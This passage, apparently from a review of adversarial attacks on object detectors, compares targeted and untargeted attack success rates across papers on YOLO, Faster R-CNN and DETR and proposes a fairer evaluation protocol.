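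Small changes to the loss can matter as much as the attacker's goal. When Jayasundara and colleagues used a loss that compared attention weights after softmax, their attack left an mAP of 7.96%, about eight times as high as when the loss compared the raw scores. Someone comparing a targeted attack with an untargeted one could easily mistake the effect of such a change for a difference in difficulty.

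### Removing, relabelling and adding without access to the model

*Out-of-the-box* provides a closer comparison of goals and introduces BlackCAtt, which looks for a minimal set of pixels that is enough to produce a detection and changes only pixels in that set. On YOLOv11, about 62% of these sets extended beyond the detected box, which may help explain why changing one object can disturb another.

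The study tested BlackCAtt and three existing black-box methods on COCO images in which the detector found exactly one object. The table gives the success rates on YOLOv11 for versions of the attacks that had access to the detector's confidence scores. Each method ran for up to 3,500 iterations.

| Method | Limit on the change | Remove the detection | Change its label | Add a detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
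| Square Attack | Euclidean size | 27.7% | 5.4% | 79.2% |
| PRFA | Euclidean size | 17.7% | 0.2% | 55.6% |
| BlackCAtt | Euclidean size | 22.8% | 1.4% | 68.3% |
| Sparse-RS | 0.5% of values | 76.9% | 5.6% | 88.2% |
| BlackCAtt, sparse version | 0.5% of values | 58.2% | 4.6% | 65.3% |

For every method, adding a detection was easiest and changing a label was hardest. None of these attacks aimed for a particular label or box, since any different label counted as a change and any new object counted as an addition. If the search stayed the same, requiring a particular label could only lower the values in the second-to-last column further.

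Targeted attacks may fail partly because of how they search for perturbations. The study suggests that its loss for changing labels gives the attack too little guidance, so low success rates don't necessarily mean that suitable perturbations are rare.

### Visible patches and a "targeted" attack with one class

In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) tested PatchBandit, an attack that needs only the detector's boxes and scores. It learns where a visible square patch works best, adjusts the pattern by trying random variations, and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls.

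An attack succeeds if the class the detector was originally most confident in loses at least 0.25 in confidence and ends at 0.10 or below. PatchBandit succeeded on 77.5% of images with YOLOv5, 89.7% with Faster R-CNN and 59.1% with YOLOS, a transformer-based detector. The median patch covered 8.3% of the image on YOLOv5 and YOLOS but 0.9% on Faster R-CNN.

PatchBandit lets the attacker choose which class to suppress but not what replaces it. In one example, the detector labeled a boat as a cat with a confidence of 0.92, although the attacker had not chosen that label. The attack would also have succeeded if the detector had missed the boat entirely. Its query count is hard to compare with those of other attacks because the paper gives the median on YOLOv5 as 49 in one place and 1,079 in another.

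An attack with "targeted" in its name is not necessarily used to force a chosen label either. In *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*, Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025) tested 1,764 combinations of attacking and attacked models using the fabrication attack from TOG (Targeted Adversarial Objectness Gradient). They merged all types of ship into a single class, "maritime object", so the attack had no wrong label to target. They measured the relative fall in mAP.

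### Why figures from different papers mislead

*Corrupting Attention* removed 97.7% of DETR's mAP, and TFA put a chosen object into Faster R-CNN's output in 42.1% of attempts on COCO. These figures don't show which attack is more effective, because only TFA's measures how often the detector output what the attacker chose. Nguyen and colleagues left success rates out of their evaluation because each paper defines success differently.

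Even figures in the same table may not be comparable. Jayasundara and colleagues' main comparison includes attacks with budgets of about 8 to 20 levels that ran for between 10 and more than 3,000 steps. They take the results for earlier attacks from the AFOG paper. Some attacks used the gradients of the detector under attack, while others computed their perturbations on a substitute. DAG left DETR with an mAP of 28.6%, but its perturbations were computed on a substitute, so the result shows little about what DAG could do with direct access to DETR.

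The choice of victim detector can also affect an attack's success rate more than the choice of goal. In the intent-obfuscation experiment, vanishing attacks succeeded about eight times as often on YOLOv3 as on Faster R-CNN. Within YOLOv3, they succeeded about twice as often as mislabelling attacks. The IoU threshold also matters, because an attack that puts the chosen label on a badly placed box may count as a success at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5.

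### A fair test

A fair test would use the same images, detector, budget and number of steps for every goal, and treat the detector's output on the original image as correct. The goals could become stricter one condition at a time:

| Goal | Condition added to those above it |
|---|---|
| Any error | A detection is missing, added, relabelled or displaced to an IoU below 0.5 |
| Disturb a chosen object | The object has no correctly labelled box with an IoU of at least 0.5 |
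| Any wrong label | A box with another label overlaps the object with an IoU of at least 0.3 |
| Chosen label | That box has the label the attacker requested |
| Chosen label and box | The box has an IoU of at least 0.75 with the requested box |
| Exact list | All other detections keep their labels and places, and no new ones appear |

The requested box could be the original shifted sideways by a quarter of its width, which gives the two an IoU of 0.6. A box that stays in place then fails the 0.75 test. Any box that passes has an IoU of at least 0.35 with the original, so the two position requirements do not conflict. Vanishing would need a separate branch after the second goal, because an object cannot both vanish and get a new label. Fabrication would need its own sequence of goals on an empty part of the image, starting with any new object and ending with a chosen label at chosen coordinates.

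Each goal should have a loss designed for it and the same number of random starting points. The experimenter would then score every altered image against every goal. An image that meets a strict goal also meets all the easier ones, so a weak untargeted search could not make causing an arbitrary error look harder than forcing a chosen label. The experimenter should choose the target labels before the attacks begin and include likely, random and unlikely ones.

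For each image and goal, the experimenter would search budgets from, for example, 1 to 32 levels for the smallest that works, saving each perturbed image in 8-bit format before testing it. This would measure the gap between $\epsilon_U$ and $\epsilon_T$ more directly than success rates at a single budget, although it would still give only upper limits on both. Repeating the test with 10, 100 and 1,000 steps would show how much of the gap comes from stopping too early. Testing random noise at each budget would show how often the easiest goal is met without an attack.
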